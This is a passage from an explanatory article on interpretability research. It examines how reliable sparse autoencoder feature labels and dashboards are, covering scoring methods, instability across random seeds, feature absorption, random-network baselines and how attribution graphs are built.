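The correlation is 0.65 for "words ending in s" and 0.97 for "plural nouns". Without the word "glass", both labels would get the same score, so the score depends heavily on the test text. Partly for this reason, Bricken and colleagues included twenty examples of a feature's top tokens in other contexts among their sixty test examples. Real scores are often far lower. Bau Lab's *Automated Interpretability*, a set of course notes, reports that the neurons in layer 10 averaged 0.147 in OpenAI's study.

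Detection scoring gives the language model an easier task. EleutherAI shows it the label and five passages at a time, drawn from a mix of passages that do and don't activate the feature, and asks which ones do. Suppose five of ten passages activate the feature, and the model picks four of those but also two of the inactive ones. It has judged four active and three inactive passages correctly, so its accuracy is 0.7.

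This kind of scoring ignores where in the passage the feature fires. If a feature fires on "the" before the name of a river, the label "rivers" could score well on detection but misidentify the token. EleutherAI's fuzzing method checks for this by marking tokens in each passage and asking whether the marks are in the right places. It uses seven examples from each tenth of the activation range, five marked correctly and two incorrectly, for seventy judgements per label.

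A balanced test can also make a label look better than it is. Suppose a feature is active in one passage out of every thousand, and a label matches 80 per cent of the active passages and 1 per cent of the inactive ones. On a test with equal numbers of each, the label's accuracy would be about 90 per cent. But in 100,000 ordinary passages, it would match 80 active ones and 999 inactive ones, so more than nine in ten of its matches would be wrong. Bricken and colleagues tried weighting their examples by how often they occur in ordinary text. Many features then scored close to zero, because even a small rate of false positives lowered the score sharply, and almost always predicting no activation could score well. Neither version of the test is obviously right, and Hanna and colleagues call the evaluation of labels an open question.

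High scores don't show that a model learned a feature during training, either. Bricken and colleagues shuffled the entries of each weight matrix in their model and trained a dictionary on the shuffled version. Its features got a higher median simulation score than those of the real model, because many of them fired on a single token, which is easy to describe and predict. The real features did better on a different test, in which the researchers gave Claude each label with 100 output tokens, half promoted by the feature and half random, and asked which would plausibly come next. Median accuracy was 74 per cent for the real model's features, 53 per cent for its neurons and 50 per cent, which is chance, for the shuffled model's features.

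A good simulation or detection score supports the claim that a feature fires on X. If the test includes hard cases, the score also supports the claim that the feature represents X. According to Neuronpedia's documentation, only some explanations have scores, which go up to 100. Clicking a score shows how it was computed.

### Testing a feature on new text

The live test on a feature's page shows the feature's activation on each token of a sentence the reader types in, so readers can try hard cases themselves. *Announcing Neuronpedia platform for accelerating research*, the site's relaunch announcement, demonstrates the test with a GPT2-Small feature that seems to be about Star Wars. In a test sentence about Obi-Wan and Palpatine, the feature activates on both names.

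That test could have contradicted the label, but it was fairly easy to pass. Names from other science fiction films, or a passage about Star Wars that mentions no characters, would be more informative. Live testing is the only part of the page that can easily reveal misses, because visitors can enter their own examples of X and see whether the feature activates. The announcement describes live testing as a weak form of red teaming, meaning a deliberate attempt to disprove a claim. It helps distinguish a feature that represents X from one that activates on something similar, but it doesn't show what the model does with the feature.

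Visitors to Neuronpedia can also enter text and see which features respond to it most strongly. The site saves these results so that people can share them. According to its privacy terms, it does not cache one-off tests of a single feature, because they take little compute to run again. If a visitor finds a sentence that contradicts a label, later visitors won't know about it unless that visitor leaves a comment or adds a better explanation.

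## When do maximally activating examples mislead?

When a feature's top passages all share a topic, a label based on that topic is often roughly right. But the label can be wrong because the passages come from a single corpus, because they show only the strongest activations, or because they leave out text on which the feature didn't fire. Researchers ran into the single-corpus problem while studying individual neurons, before sparse autoencoders became a common tool for language models.

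### One neuron, four corpora

In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied BERT, a Google language model that turns text into vectors rather than continuing it. They ran 624,712 sentences through the model from four corpora: Quora questions, two sets of Wikipedia text, and a collection of online novels. Each sentence produced a final-layer vector of 768 numbers, which they treated as neurons. For a given neuron, they listed the ten sentences with the highest values in each corpus.

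In the Quora list for neuron 221, people asked about the meaning of songs by Eric Clapton, Johnny Cash and Tears for Fears. In one of the Wikipedia lists, the sentences began with a date, including one about Everton's plans for a new stadium. The sentences from novels described characters pulling a document out of a briefcase or a walkie-talkie out of a coat. Someone who saw only one of these lists would have labeled the neuron with confidence, but each list would have led to a different label.

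Annotators looked for patterns in lists of ten sentences without knowing whether a list held top-activating sentences or random ones. Two annotators judged each list, and both found a pattern for 20 of 25 neurons, compared with 4 of 29 random lists, so the themes in the top sentences were mostly real. But both also found a pattern for 27 of 33 randomly chosen directions, so a clear theme did not set neurons apart from arbitrary directions. The neurons averaged 2.5 different patterns each across the four corpora.

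Bolukbasi and colleagues give three reasons why maximally activating examples can mislead. First, the corpora occupy different regions of the model's vector space, so a simple classifier could tell from a sentence's vector which corpus it came from. Second, sentences with similar meanings lie close together within a region, so the ten sentences furthest along almost any direction are likely to be near each other and share a topic. Third, people vary in how readily they see patterns. One annotator reported 23 patterns in 40 lists, while another reported 40 in 25.

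Some directions did keep their meaning across corpora. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23 to 30 per cent of neuron–word pairs within a single corpus, but for only 1.9 per cent in all four corpora. That is still far more than chance would produce, since a steady trend would appear by luck in only 1.7 per cent of cases in a single corpus, and much less often in all four.

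"An Interpretability Illusion for BERT" found that the sentences that most activate a neuron can suggest different concepts in different corpora, and recommended testing every interpretation on several corpora. The finding may not fully apply to SAE features, because a BERT neuron has some value on every sentence, whereas an SAE feature is zero on most text. But a Neuronpedia page usually draws its passages from one corpus, so an interpretation based on them may still fail on other text.

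### Precision and recall for a label

Two numbers help to show how far a label holds beyond the top passages. Both treat the label as a prediction of where the feature fires. Precision is the share of texts fitting the label on which the feature fires, and recall is the share of texts activating the feature that fit the label. (Some papers treat the feature as the prediction instead, which swaps the two names.)

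Suppose the top 20 passages for a feature are all about nuclear weapons, and its page has that label. A researcher runs 100,000 passages through the model, finds that the feature fires in 1,000 of them, and sorts these by their highest activation:

| Highest activation | Passages where the feature fires | Of these, about nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|
| 8 to 10 | 50 | 50 |
| 5 to 8 | 100 | 80 |
| 2 to 5 | 250 | 75 |
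| 0 to 2 | 600 | 45 |
| Total | 1,000 | 250 |

The corpus contains 400 passages about nuclear weapons, so the feature misses 150 of them. Then:

precision = 250 / 400 = 0.625

recall = 250 / 1,000 = 0.25

Three quarters of the passages that activate the feature are about something else, although the label fits every one of the top 50.

A defender of the label could restrict it to strong activations. If only activations of 5 or more count, recall rises to 130/150, or 0.87, but precision falls to 130/400, or 0.33, because the feature responds strongly to only a third of the passages about nuclear weapons. A defender could also argue that weak activations matter less. If the average activations in the four ranges are 9, 6, 3 and 1, passages about nuclear weapons make up a quarter of the active passages but contribute half of the total activation (1,200 of 2,400). Only an intervention could show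 whether the weak activations matter to the model's output.

Detection scoring can expose the problem, depending on which passages go into the test. A judge model that recognises text about nuclear weapons perfectly, tested on equal numbers of active and inactive passages, would score almost 100 per cent if the active ones all came from the top range. If they were a fair sample of all 1,000, it would pick out only a quarter of them, and its accuracy would drop to about 62 per cent. Neither test is likely to reveal the 150 misses, because they are scattered among 99,000 inactive passages, and a random sample of 50 of those would include a miss only about 7 per cent of the time.

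*Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) shows a feature whose strongest activations relate to nuclear weapons, while its weaker ones include "troops" in a sentence about Afghanistan and Iraq. Another feature, apparently about the Space Shuttle, fires more weakly on "shuttle" in other contexts and on "enterprise" where the text means the aircraft carrier USS Enterprise. These weaker activations aren't arbitrary, though they look noisy. The first feature might track military force in general, with nuclear weapons as the extreme case, and the label "nuclear weapons" would then be too narrow.

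### How accurate were the best labels?

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) measured the precision and recall of the labels GPT-4 wrote for OpenAI's neuron project. They sampled 300 neurons whose labels were among the best available, with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To measure precision, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fitted each label and put each one in a sentence. To measure recall, they searched a large corpus for text that activated each neuron and asked GPT-3.5 whether it fitted the label. They also checked the test sentences by hand.

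The labels had an average precision of 0.64 and an average recall of 0.50. The neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on Wednesday but not on Thursday, and the neuron labelled "color-related words" fired on violet and pink but not on magenta. Within this group, labels with higher GPT-4 scores were no more accurate. The correlation between the score and a combined measure of precision and recall was −0.1, which may be partly due to the narrow range of scores.

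Huang and colleagues explain how a bad label could score well. Suppose a neuron fires only on "2000", but its label is "year 2000 and 2001". The GPT-4 score used ten passages, the five that activated the neuron most and five random ones. If one passage in a thousand contains "2001", the five random passages would include "2001" only about 0.5 per cent of the time. The label would therefore nearly always get a perfect score, although the neuron fires on only one of the two years the label covers.

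They also tested whether the neurons did what their GPT-4 explanations suggested. For example, they gave the model the prompt "The year after 2023 is", replaced the values of selected neurons with their values from "The year after 2000 is", and checked whether the answer changed to 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by those explanations worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose measured activity best tracked the concept worked much better. They found no task where changing a single neuron was enough.

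This causal result is harder to interpret than the precision and recall figures. If a model spreads a concept over hundreds of neurons, changing one may have no effect even when its label is right. Researchers have since moved from neurons to SAE features, so the figures of 0.64 and 0.50 shouldn't serve as estimates for a current dashboard. The method is still useful because it tests a label on purpose-made examples of the concept, which a random sample may not contain.

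Some labels are too vague to test in this way. More than 30 per cent of those in the OpenAI dataset included the phrase "related to". Another label, "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods", leaves it unclear whether question marks count, and its measured precision depends on whether they do. Huang and colleagues suggested using a formal language instead of English, and *Semantic Regexes* (2025) has since proposed a structured language for labelling features.

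### What top passages leave out

Top passages also can't show when a feature fails to fire on relevant text. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) measured how common these misses are. They collected 15 activating passages for each feature, ten from the top and five sampled with more weight on stronger activations, and asked GPT-4.1-mini to write ten new texts like them. A feature's sensitivity is the share of the new texts on which it fires. The method doesn't use feature labels, so a bad label can't cause a low score.

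One study tested whether features in an SAE trained on Gemma-2-2B, which has about a million features, fire on new texts that resemble their own activating examples. Most of the tested features did well. But of the 1,347 whose labels scored at least 0.9 on a standard automated test, 82 (about 6 per cent) fired on half of the new texts or fewer, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. Absorption, in which a more specific feature fires in place of a general one, causes some of these misses.

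The generated texts might have failed to activate the feature because GPT-4.1-mini imitated the examples poorly. To test this, the researchers showed people a feature's activating passages next to one further text, without saying where the text came from. Participants rated 79 per cent of the generated texts that had failed to activate the feature as indistinguishable from the examples, compared with 83 per cent of real activating passages. This is good evidence that poor imitation did not cause the failures, and that people could not have spotted them by reading the passages.

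The figure of 6 per cent applies only to the features left after Tian and colleagues excluded rare ones and any that stopped firing on shortened passages. These exclusions removed 79 per cent of the features in SAEs of this size, and the remaining features were probably simpler than average. Tian and colleagues also found that average sensitivity fell as dictionaries got wider, so the problem may grow as researchers train larger ones.

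### Which scores catch a wrong label?

A common way to check a label is to read the top examples and ask whether it fits them. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) shows that this measures only recall, and only for strong activations. The paper gives an example with six images: two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. A neuron fires on the dogs and the cat, so the label "pet" has perfect precision and recall. The label "animal" also has perfect recall, but its precision is 0.5 because the neuron fires on only half of the animals. "Dog" has a precision of 1 but a recall of 0.67 because it misses the cat. Someone who looks only at the top images can reject "dog" but can't choose between "pet" and "animal".

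Oikarinen and colleagues then tested 18 ways of scoring labels. They randomly removed half of the cases the correct label covered, making it too specific, or added extra cases, making it too general, and checked whether the score dropped. Only five measures passed both tests, including ordinary correlation and the F1 score, which combines precision and recall. Recall alone failed, as did scoring on a mixture of top and random examples, which is how OpenAI had scored its neurons. AUROC, which many recent papers still report, also failed. It measures the chance that a random active example gets a higher prediction than a random inactive one.

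Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *FADE*, avoid a single score and use four:

- Clarity: does text written to fit the label activate the feature?
- Responsiveness: in ordinary text, does the feature activate more strongly where the concept is present?
- Purity: do strong activations occur only where the concept is present?
- Faithfulness: does changing the feature's activation make the model write more about the concept?

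The scores can differ in informative ways. One feature in their study responds to the expression "under someone's belt", but its label is "belt". Responsiveness and purity are high because the passages that activate the feature mention a belt, but clarity is low because new sentences about belts mostly don't activate it. They also looked at neurons that another research group had labelled in a version of Llama 3.1 8B. The 10 per cent with the best simulation scores did only slightly better than the rest on clarity and responsiveness, and worse on purity.

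The model that judges whether passages match a label is another source of error. On Neuronpedia's labels for Gemma features, GPT-4o mini agreed with the larger GPT-4o on 93 per cent of the passages that GPT-4o rated as unrelated to the label, but on only 45 per cent of those it rated as a partial match. Partial matches are probably common among weak activations, so automated scores are likely to be least reliable for weak activations, where top passages are also least informative.

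Careful studies now combine several of these remedies. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives the labelling model up to ten top examples and five from each quartile of activation, then tests the label on separate articles. The test includes active examples from every quartile, random inactive examples, and harder negatives, where the feature is inactive but another with a similar decoder direction is active, to check whether the label distinguishes the feature from its neighbours. Two language models write labels, and each tests the other's. For image models, *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) compares explanations made from top examples alone with explanations that also use the images that activate a feature least.

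*SAEVerbalizer* (2026), which describes a new way of generating labels, still ranks Neuronpedia's stored examples by maximum activation and keeps up to 12 for each feature. A method that learns from those examples could miss what they leave out.

### Good dashboards from random networks

Labels can score well even when a network's weights are scrambled, as Bricken and colleagues found with their one-layer model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared each trained model with three random versions: one with its weights from before training, one with all its weights replaced by random numbers with the same mean and variance, and one randomized the same way except that it kept the trained token embeddings. As a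 control, they fed the trained model new random noise in place of every token's embedding, so that a repeated word had a different input each time.

A 70-billion-parameter Llama model labelled 100 features from each SAE, and the researchers scored the labels with fuzzing. For the largest Pythia model, the scores for the trained and random versions overlapped, and the control scored close to chance. The gap between the trained and random versions was wider in the smaller models.

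In one example from the untrained 6.9-billion-parameter model, a feature's top three passages all contain the word "trainers", and its label begins "Nouns denoting people who train others". But only the first passage is about people, at a tennis club. The second is about medical training devices, and the third is about Asics shoes. The feature responds to the word regardless of its meaning. This doesn't require a trained network, because random weights turn the same word into much the same vector each time, and an SAE can learn to detect that vector.

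So the description "this feature fires on the word 'trainers'" can be true even of a network that has learned nothing. But Heap and colleagues did find differences between the SAE features of trained and random models. They measured how widely each feature's activations were spread over different tokens. In the random models, features mostly activated on one or a few tokens at every layer. In the trained models, the spread grew in later layers, and some features had both a wide spread and a high label score.

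This gives readers a rough test for a single dashboard. A random network could have produced an equally tidy page if every passage highlights the same word, but is much less likely to have done so if the highlighted words vary widely and one specific label still fits them all. The result may also depend on the data. Heap and colleagues cite an earlier study of models trained on chess games, where SAEs found far more meaningful structure in trained models than in random ones. They suggest that language is different because its concepts are already sparse in the input.

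Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained model and made part of the SAE random instead. In one version, they let training move each decoder direction only slightly from its random starting point (cosine similarity of at least 0.8). They labelled 200 features of Gemma-2-2B from their top passages and tested the labels on active and inactive text. Average accuracy was 0.88, against 0.90 for a normal SAE. In another version, they froze the random encoder, which determines what text activates each feature. Only about 30 per cent of those features scored above 0.7 (guessing would give 0.5).

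The label test therefore depends heavily on when a feature fires and much less on its decoder direction. That makes sense, because the labels come from activations and the encoder was free to learn in the first version. Training could also change the "near-random" directions to some extent, since a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows a direction to turn by about 37 degrees. Still, a good label score is weak evidence that the model uses the decoder direction, and dashboards compute their promoted tokens from that direction.

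Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of current evaluations, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". They propose the partly random SAEs as baselines for future work. If a new kind of SAE clearly beat these baselines, its scores would mean more. The comparison did not include transcoders, which supply the features in attribution graphs, and the researchers don't claim the same gaps would appear there.

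## Is a feature with its own page a stable unit of the model?

A feature's page on Neuronpedia has a permanent address made up of a model, a layer, a dictionary and an index number. The index number identifies a feature only within one trained dictionary, even though the page looks like a catalogue entry for a part of the model. The features have no natural order. Shuffling them, while keeping each encoder row matched to its decoder column, would change their addresses but not what the dictionary does.

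Shuffling the features in a dictionary is harmless, but a new dictionary trained on the same model might not contain the same features. Some researchers hope to use dictionaries to find the units a model really uses, in which case independently trained dictionaries should contain mostly the same features. Others see a dictionary as one of many useful descriptions of the model.

### Training the same dictionary twice

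In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained two SAEs with 32,768 features each on the sixth MLP of Pythia-160M. They used the same eight billion tokens in the same order for both and changed only the random seed, which sets the starting weights. They then paired the features of the two SAEs to maximize the average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones. They counted a feature as shared if matching by encoder vectors and matching by decoder vectors gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time (an angle of up to about 46 degrees).

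Paulo and Belrose trained two SAEs on Pythia and found that only 42 per cent of the features were shared. For a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features, the figure was 30 per cent. When they trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the features in a run still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

A feature can be missing from other runs and still have a convincing label. One feature, labeled as abbreviated country names in US Supreme Court citations, had a detection score of 0.865, but its similarity to its partner in the other run was only about 0.1. On average, though, features that appeared in more runs had labels that scored higher.

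These percentages depend heavily on how the SAEs are designed and trained. Overlap fell as dictionaries got wider and rose with longer training. It was also lower for TopK SAEs, which keep a fixed number of the largest activations, than for older ReLU SAEs with a penalty on total activation. Earlier studies of small ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 had found more than 90 per cent overlap.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on one layer of GPT-2, each with 16,384 features. For each feature, they counted how many of the other 95 runs contained a similar decoder direction. About 52 per cent of features recurred in at least 95 per cent of the runs, and about 10 per cent recurred in at most 5 per cent. This result is more encouraging than Paulo and Belrose's, probably in part because only the decoders had to match and the dictionaries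 were half as wide.

Unstable features fired less than half as often as stable ones, so the researchers removed four of them for every stable feature. Removing the unstable features still did much less damage to the reconstruction and to the model's next-token predictions. As a control, the researchers trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, and stable features became rare. Recurrence therefore separates trained from random networks in a case where Heap and colleagues found that label scores may not.

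A feature may fail to recur in a second SAE trained on the same model because the two SAEs divide the same region of activation space differently. For example, a model might store some information in a plane, which one SAE covers with three decoder directions 120 degrees apart. Any point in the plane is a sum of at most two of them, in positive amounts. A second training run could produce the same three directions rotated by 60 degrees, which would cover the plane equally well. But each direction would then have a cosine similarity of only 0.5 with its nearest counterpart, so none would count as a match.

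Gerasimov and colleagues found signs of this in GPT-2, where the unstable features of one run occupied much the same subspace as those of another. They also reproduced the effect with artificial data by placing 80 features freely in a 32-dimensional space and confining another 20 to a shared plane. The 80 recurred almost every time, but the 20 recurred only about a quarter of the time. They acknowledge that this shows the mechanism can produce unstable features, not that it produces all of them.

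Google DeepMind's interpretability team told Paulo and Belrose that every SAE in the original Gemma Scope collection, which Neuronpedia hosts, started from the same random seed. If two of these SAEs contain similar features, the similarity may come partly from the shared seed.

### Dictionaries of different sizes

Even with a fixed seed, someone has to choose how many features a dictionary will have. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) call a set of units canonical if it is unique (there is only one such set), complete (nothing is missing from it) and atomic (none of its units breaks down into smaller ones). Random seeds are a problem for uniqueness, and Leask and colleagues tested completeness and atomicity.

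To test whether a smaller SAE's dictionary was complete, researchers took a GPT-2 SAE with 1,536 features and added its features one at a time to an SAE with 768. If the smaller SAE lacks the information in a feature, adding the feature should improve the reconstruction. If it already has that information, the combined dictionary counts it twice and the reconstruction gets worse. The 657 features with no close match in the smaller SAE tended to improve the reconstruction. One of them fires on the phrase "make sure", and its nearest neighbours in the smaller SAE had a similarity of only about 0.3. So a model may represent a concept even if a search of one dictionary finds no feature for it.

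To test whether features are atomic, researchers trained a "meta-SAE" on the decoder directions of an SAE with 49,152 features. It rebuilt each direction from about four components on average. A feature for Albert Einstein broke down into components for scientists, famous people, Germany and words starting with a capital E, among others. Given only the labels of a feature's components, GPT-4o mini picked the right feature from five options 73 per cent of the time, compared with 20 per cent for random guessing.

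Training for sparsity naturally produces compound features like this. If a model represents three colours and three shapes, a dictionary can use six features, with two active for a blue square. A larger dictionary can use nine, one for each combination, so that only one is active at a time. The second dictionary is sparser, but it has no feature for "blue".

The Einstein example is stronger evidence about the dictionary than about the model. The meta-SAE explained only 55 per cent of the variance in the decoder directions. The model could use "Einstein" as a single unit when it recalls facts about him, even if the direction can be divided. Leask and colleagues are unsure whether canonical units exist. They advise trying several dictionary sizes and choosing one that suits the task.

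### A feature that stays silent

Larger dictionaries also tend to split broad features into narrower ones. In *A is for Absorption*, Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) found an SAE for Gemma-2-2B with one feature for tokens starting with a lower-case "l" and another for those starting with a capital "L". This kind of splitting is fairly harmless, since both features are easy to find and label. The paper also reports and names a worse kind, absorption, in which a general feature fails to fire on some of its cases and a more specific feature fires instead.

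"A is for Absorption" studies first letters because the right answer is always known. In one layer-3 SAE, feature 6510 appears to detect words that start with S and fires on most of them, but not on "short". Feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires there instead.

The model can still identify S as the first letter of "short", so it must represent that information somewhere. To locate it, the researchers trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that finds the direction in the activations that best separates S-words from the rest. Feature 1085's decoder was only about a fifth as closely aligned with this direction as feature 6510's. But feature 1085 fired about five times as strongly on "short", so it contributed a similar amount. Setting feature 1085 to zero affected the model's choice of letter far more than zeroing any other feature. The effect disappeared when the researchers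 first removed the S direction from feature 1085.

A small calculation shows why training encourages this. Let **s** and **t** be perpendicular unit vectors, with **s** the direction for "starts with S" and **t** the direction for the word "short". The activation vector is **s** + **t** on "short" and **s** on other words that start with S.

| | Separate features | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| Encoder of the S feature | **s** | **s** − **t** |
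| Decoder of the "short" feature | **t** | (**s** + **t**)/√2 |
| S feature's activation on other S-words | 1 | 1 |
| S feature's activation on "short" | 1 | 0 |
| "Short" feature's activation on "short" | 1 | 1.41 |
| Total activation on "short" | 2 | 1.41 |

Both versions rebuild every vector exactly, but the absorbed version uses one active feature on "short" instead of two, and less total activation, so it scores better on the training objective. Chanin and colleagues got the same result in a simulation where one feature fired only when another did. When the features were independent, the SAE recovered all of them.

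They found absorption in all of the hundreds of SAEs they tested, and more of it in wider and sparser ones. Their count is probably too low, because it includes only cases where the general feature doesn't activate at all and one other feature clearly dominates. Later work has adopted the first-letter test as a benchmark. *Tree SAE* (2026) uses it on a design that builds hierarchy into the dictionary, and *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) adds a measure of partial absorption and extends the test to other families of concepts.

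A feature's top passages can't show such misses. Training with another seed might not reveal them either, because the objective rewards the same shortcut in every run, so a feature could recur with similar gaps each time. Someone who wants to use a feature to monitor for deception, for example, would need to test it on many known cases.

### Transcoder features that match neurons

Unlike a feature, a neuron is part of the model itself, so it keeps the same index no matter how many dictionaries people train. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) found that many transcoder features in attribution graphs closely match single neurons.

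They call a transcoder feature a "neuron feature" if its encoder and decoder both have a cosine similarity above a threshold, usually 0.6 or 0.7, with the same neuron. In the models they studied, a neuron's output can be strongly positive or strongly negative, and different input directions produce the two cases, so they treat each neuron as two units.

Across 13 open-source transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, neuron features usually made up a small part of the dictionary but fired much more often than other features. In one dictionary two thirds of the way through Gemma 3 4B, for example, they were 9 per cent of the features but accounted for 64 per cent of the activations.

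The researchers also used circuit-tracer to generate up to 200 attribution graphs for each of nine transcoders. The table gives the percentage of feature nodes that were neuron features, at a threshold of 0.6, after they kept the 25 most influential features per token:

| Model | Early third of layers | Middle third | Late third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 11 | 34 | 45 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 | 33 | 45 |
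| Gemma 3 4B | 15 | 29 | 56 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 16 | 37 | 66 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 15 | 30 | 72 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 11 | 16 | 38 |
| Qwen 3 1.7B | 25 | 19 | 49 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 27 | 54 | 46 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 22 | 63 | 53 |

For roughly half the features in the later part of a typical graph, a reader could check the label against a matching neuron, which doesn't depend on the transcoder. This check is possible much less often in early layers.

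Neuron features were also more likely to recur when the seed changed. Shabalin and Piotrowski trained pairs of TopK transcoders with different seeds on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B. With about 32,000 features, 9,800 recurred in the other run, and 7,600 of those were neuron features. With a million features, only 22,000 recurred, or about 2 per cent. Features that matched no neuron often stayed fairly close to their random starting directions, which helps explain why they changed with the seed.

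The paper's abstract says that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, but its results for JumpReLU transcoders, in which each feature has its own learned activation threshold, complicate this. These transcoders had far more recurring features. At a width of 262,000, about 67,000 features recurred, and only 13,000 of them were neuron features. The other four-fifths or so matched no single neuron, and the researchers don't explain what they are. Gemma Scope's transcoders are also JumpReLU transcoders, so the question matters for many of the graphs on Neuronpedia.

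Interventions also gave mixed results. Earlier work had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B largely to 28 neurons in one layer. Shabalin and Piotrowski identified 87 transcoder features that write to the same part of the activation space. Removing the contributions of all 87 lowered the model's accuracy on addition from 94 to 31 per cent. Removing only the 63 that closely matched a neuron lowered it to 75 per cent, and removing the other 24 alone had no noticeable effect. The researchers regard those 24 as artefacts of incomplete training, but accuracy fell much further when all 87 were removed, which suggests that the 24 may matter in combination with the other 63.

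Transcoders find some things that single neurons don't. For 1,500 common two-word phrases such as "social security", the researchers picked the best-performing early-layer feature and checked whether its top passage contained the phrase. It did for 76 per cent of the phrases with a Gemma 3 4B transcoder, but for almost none when they used neurons instead. In another case, the model used three polysemantic neurons for the colour red, and the transcoder combined neurons into cleaner "red" features. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model represents such features itself.

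### Are the features useful anyway?

A description doesn't have to be unique to be useful, so critics have also tested whether dictionaries help with practical tasks. In a 2025 study by Kantamneni and colleagues, SAE features did not beat ordinary logistic regression on 113 yes-or-no classification tasks. Shabalin and Piotrowski extended the study by comparing the best single neuron with the best single transcoder feature on the same tasks, and neurons did at least as well in all eight models. For Gemma 2 2B, the average score was 0.85 for neurons and 0.78 for transcoder features, where 0.5 is chance. The AxBench result on steering is similar.

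These results count against the view that dictionaries find a model's real units. If a model had a single unit for toxicity and an SAE had found it, that feature should be a very good toxicity detector. But classification also favours the baselines. Logistic regression needs labelled examples of a concept already chosen, whereas an SAE learns from unlabelled activations and can find concepts that nobody thought to look for, an ability the 113 tasks don't measure. Shi and colleagues conclude that recovered features support useful detection and intervention in particular settings.

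The best evidence that features are discovered units rather than arbitrary descriptions is that about half of them recurred in nearly every run on GPT-2, carried most of the signal, and mostly disappeared when the model's weights were random. Some of the instability looks fixable. Gerasimov and colleagues pooled features from several runs, built new SAEs from the ones that recurred most, and after brief further training got nearly the same reconstruction quality as before.

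Paulo and Belrose instead call an SAE's features a "pragmatically useful decomposition" of activation space. Their view fits the features that don't recur across seeds. It also fits compound features and the gaps left by absorption, which might remain even if seeds agreed better. On the current evidence, their view is the safer default for any single page. The usual dashboard panels don't show whether a feature recurs, and finding out requires training at least one more dictionary. Without that check, "this SAE has a feature that fires on plural subjects" is a safer claim than "the model has a plural-subject feature".

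## How is an attribution graph computed, pruned and scored?

In a finished attribution graph for "The keys on the cabinet", an arrow might run from a plural-noun feature to a feature that promotes plural verbs. The software computes the arrow's weight from a modified copy of the language model, which it builds anew for each prompt. Ameisen and colleagues call this copy the local replacement model. The edges, pruning and scores all describe the copy, so their value as evidence about the original model depends heavily on how closely the copy resembles it.

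### Building a copy that matches on one prompt

Computing an attribution graph starts with a set of trained transcoders covering every MLP layer. The simplest way to use them is to replace each MLP's output with the transcoders' reconstruction and run the result as a language model. This is the plain replacement model. Ameisen and colleagues tested it on an 18-layer research model, using a cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with ten million features, about 88 of them active on a typical token. Its most likely next token matched the original model's on 50 per cent of test prompts. The test excluded easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly but with less than 80 per cent confidence. Even so, a model that disagrees with the original half the time is a poor guide to what the original did on a particular prompt. The mismatch is partly due to errors building up across layers,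 because a bad reconstruction at one layer gives the next layer the wrong input.

The local version gets around this by fitting itself to a single prompt. The software runs the original model on the prompt, records what happened inside, and then makes three changes:

1. Transcoder features take the place of the neurons in every MLP.
2. Attention patterns and normalisation denominators keep the values they had in the original run.
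3. At each layer and token position, the software adds a fixed error vector, equal to the original MLP output minus the transcoders' reconstruction.

The second change holds the attention weights and normalisation factors fixed, which leaves the features' own activation functions as the only nonlinear steps. Computing attention weights is nonlinear, but moving information between positions is linear once the weights are fixed. If "cabinet" gives "keys" a weight of 0.5, then doubling the information at "keys" doubles what arrives at "cabinet". Similarly, the model divides the residual stream by a measure of its size before each attention or MLP part, and this division is linear only if that measure is held fixed. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can't explain why "cabinet" attended to "keys".

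The third change makes the copy's activations and outputs match the original's exactly. If an MLP outputs (2, 3, 4, 0.3) and the transcoders output (2, 3, 4, 0), the error vector is (0, 0, 0, 0.3), and adding it back restores the MLP's output.

Adding the error vector reproduces the original MLP output exactly for any transcoder, however bad. If y is the original output and ŷ the reconstruction, the error vector is y − ŷ, and ŷ + (y − ŷ) = y whatever ŷ is. A broken transcoder that always produced zeros would get an error vector equal to the whole MLP output. The exact match is therefore no evidence that the features work the way the original MLPs do.

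The copy and the original can agree on a prompt and then respond differently when somebody changes a feature. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation. The curve x² and the line 6x − 9 both equal 9 and have the same slope at x = 3, but at x = 5 the curve equals 25 and the line equals 21. Even a transcoder with no reconstruction error on its training text could have learned a different function, and the difference might only become apparent on unusual text.

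The error vectors are also sizeable. The largest CLTs had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5 per cent for the 18-layer model and 21.7 per cent for Claude 3.5 Haiku.

### What an edge measures

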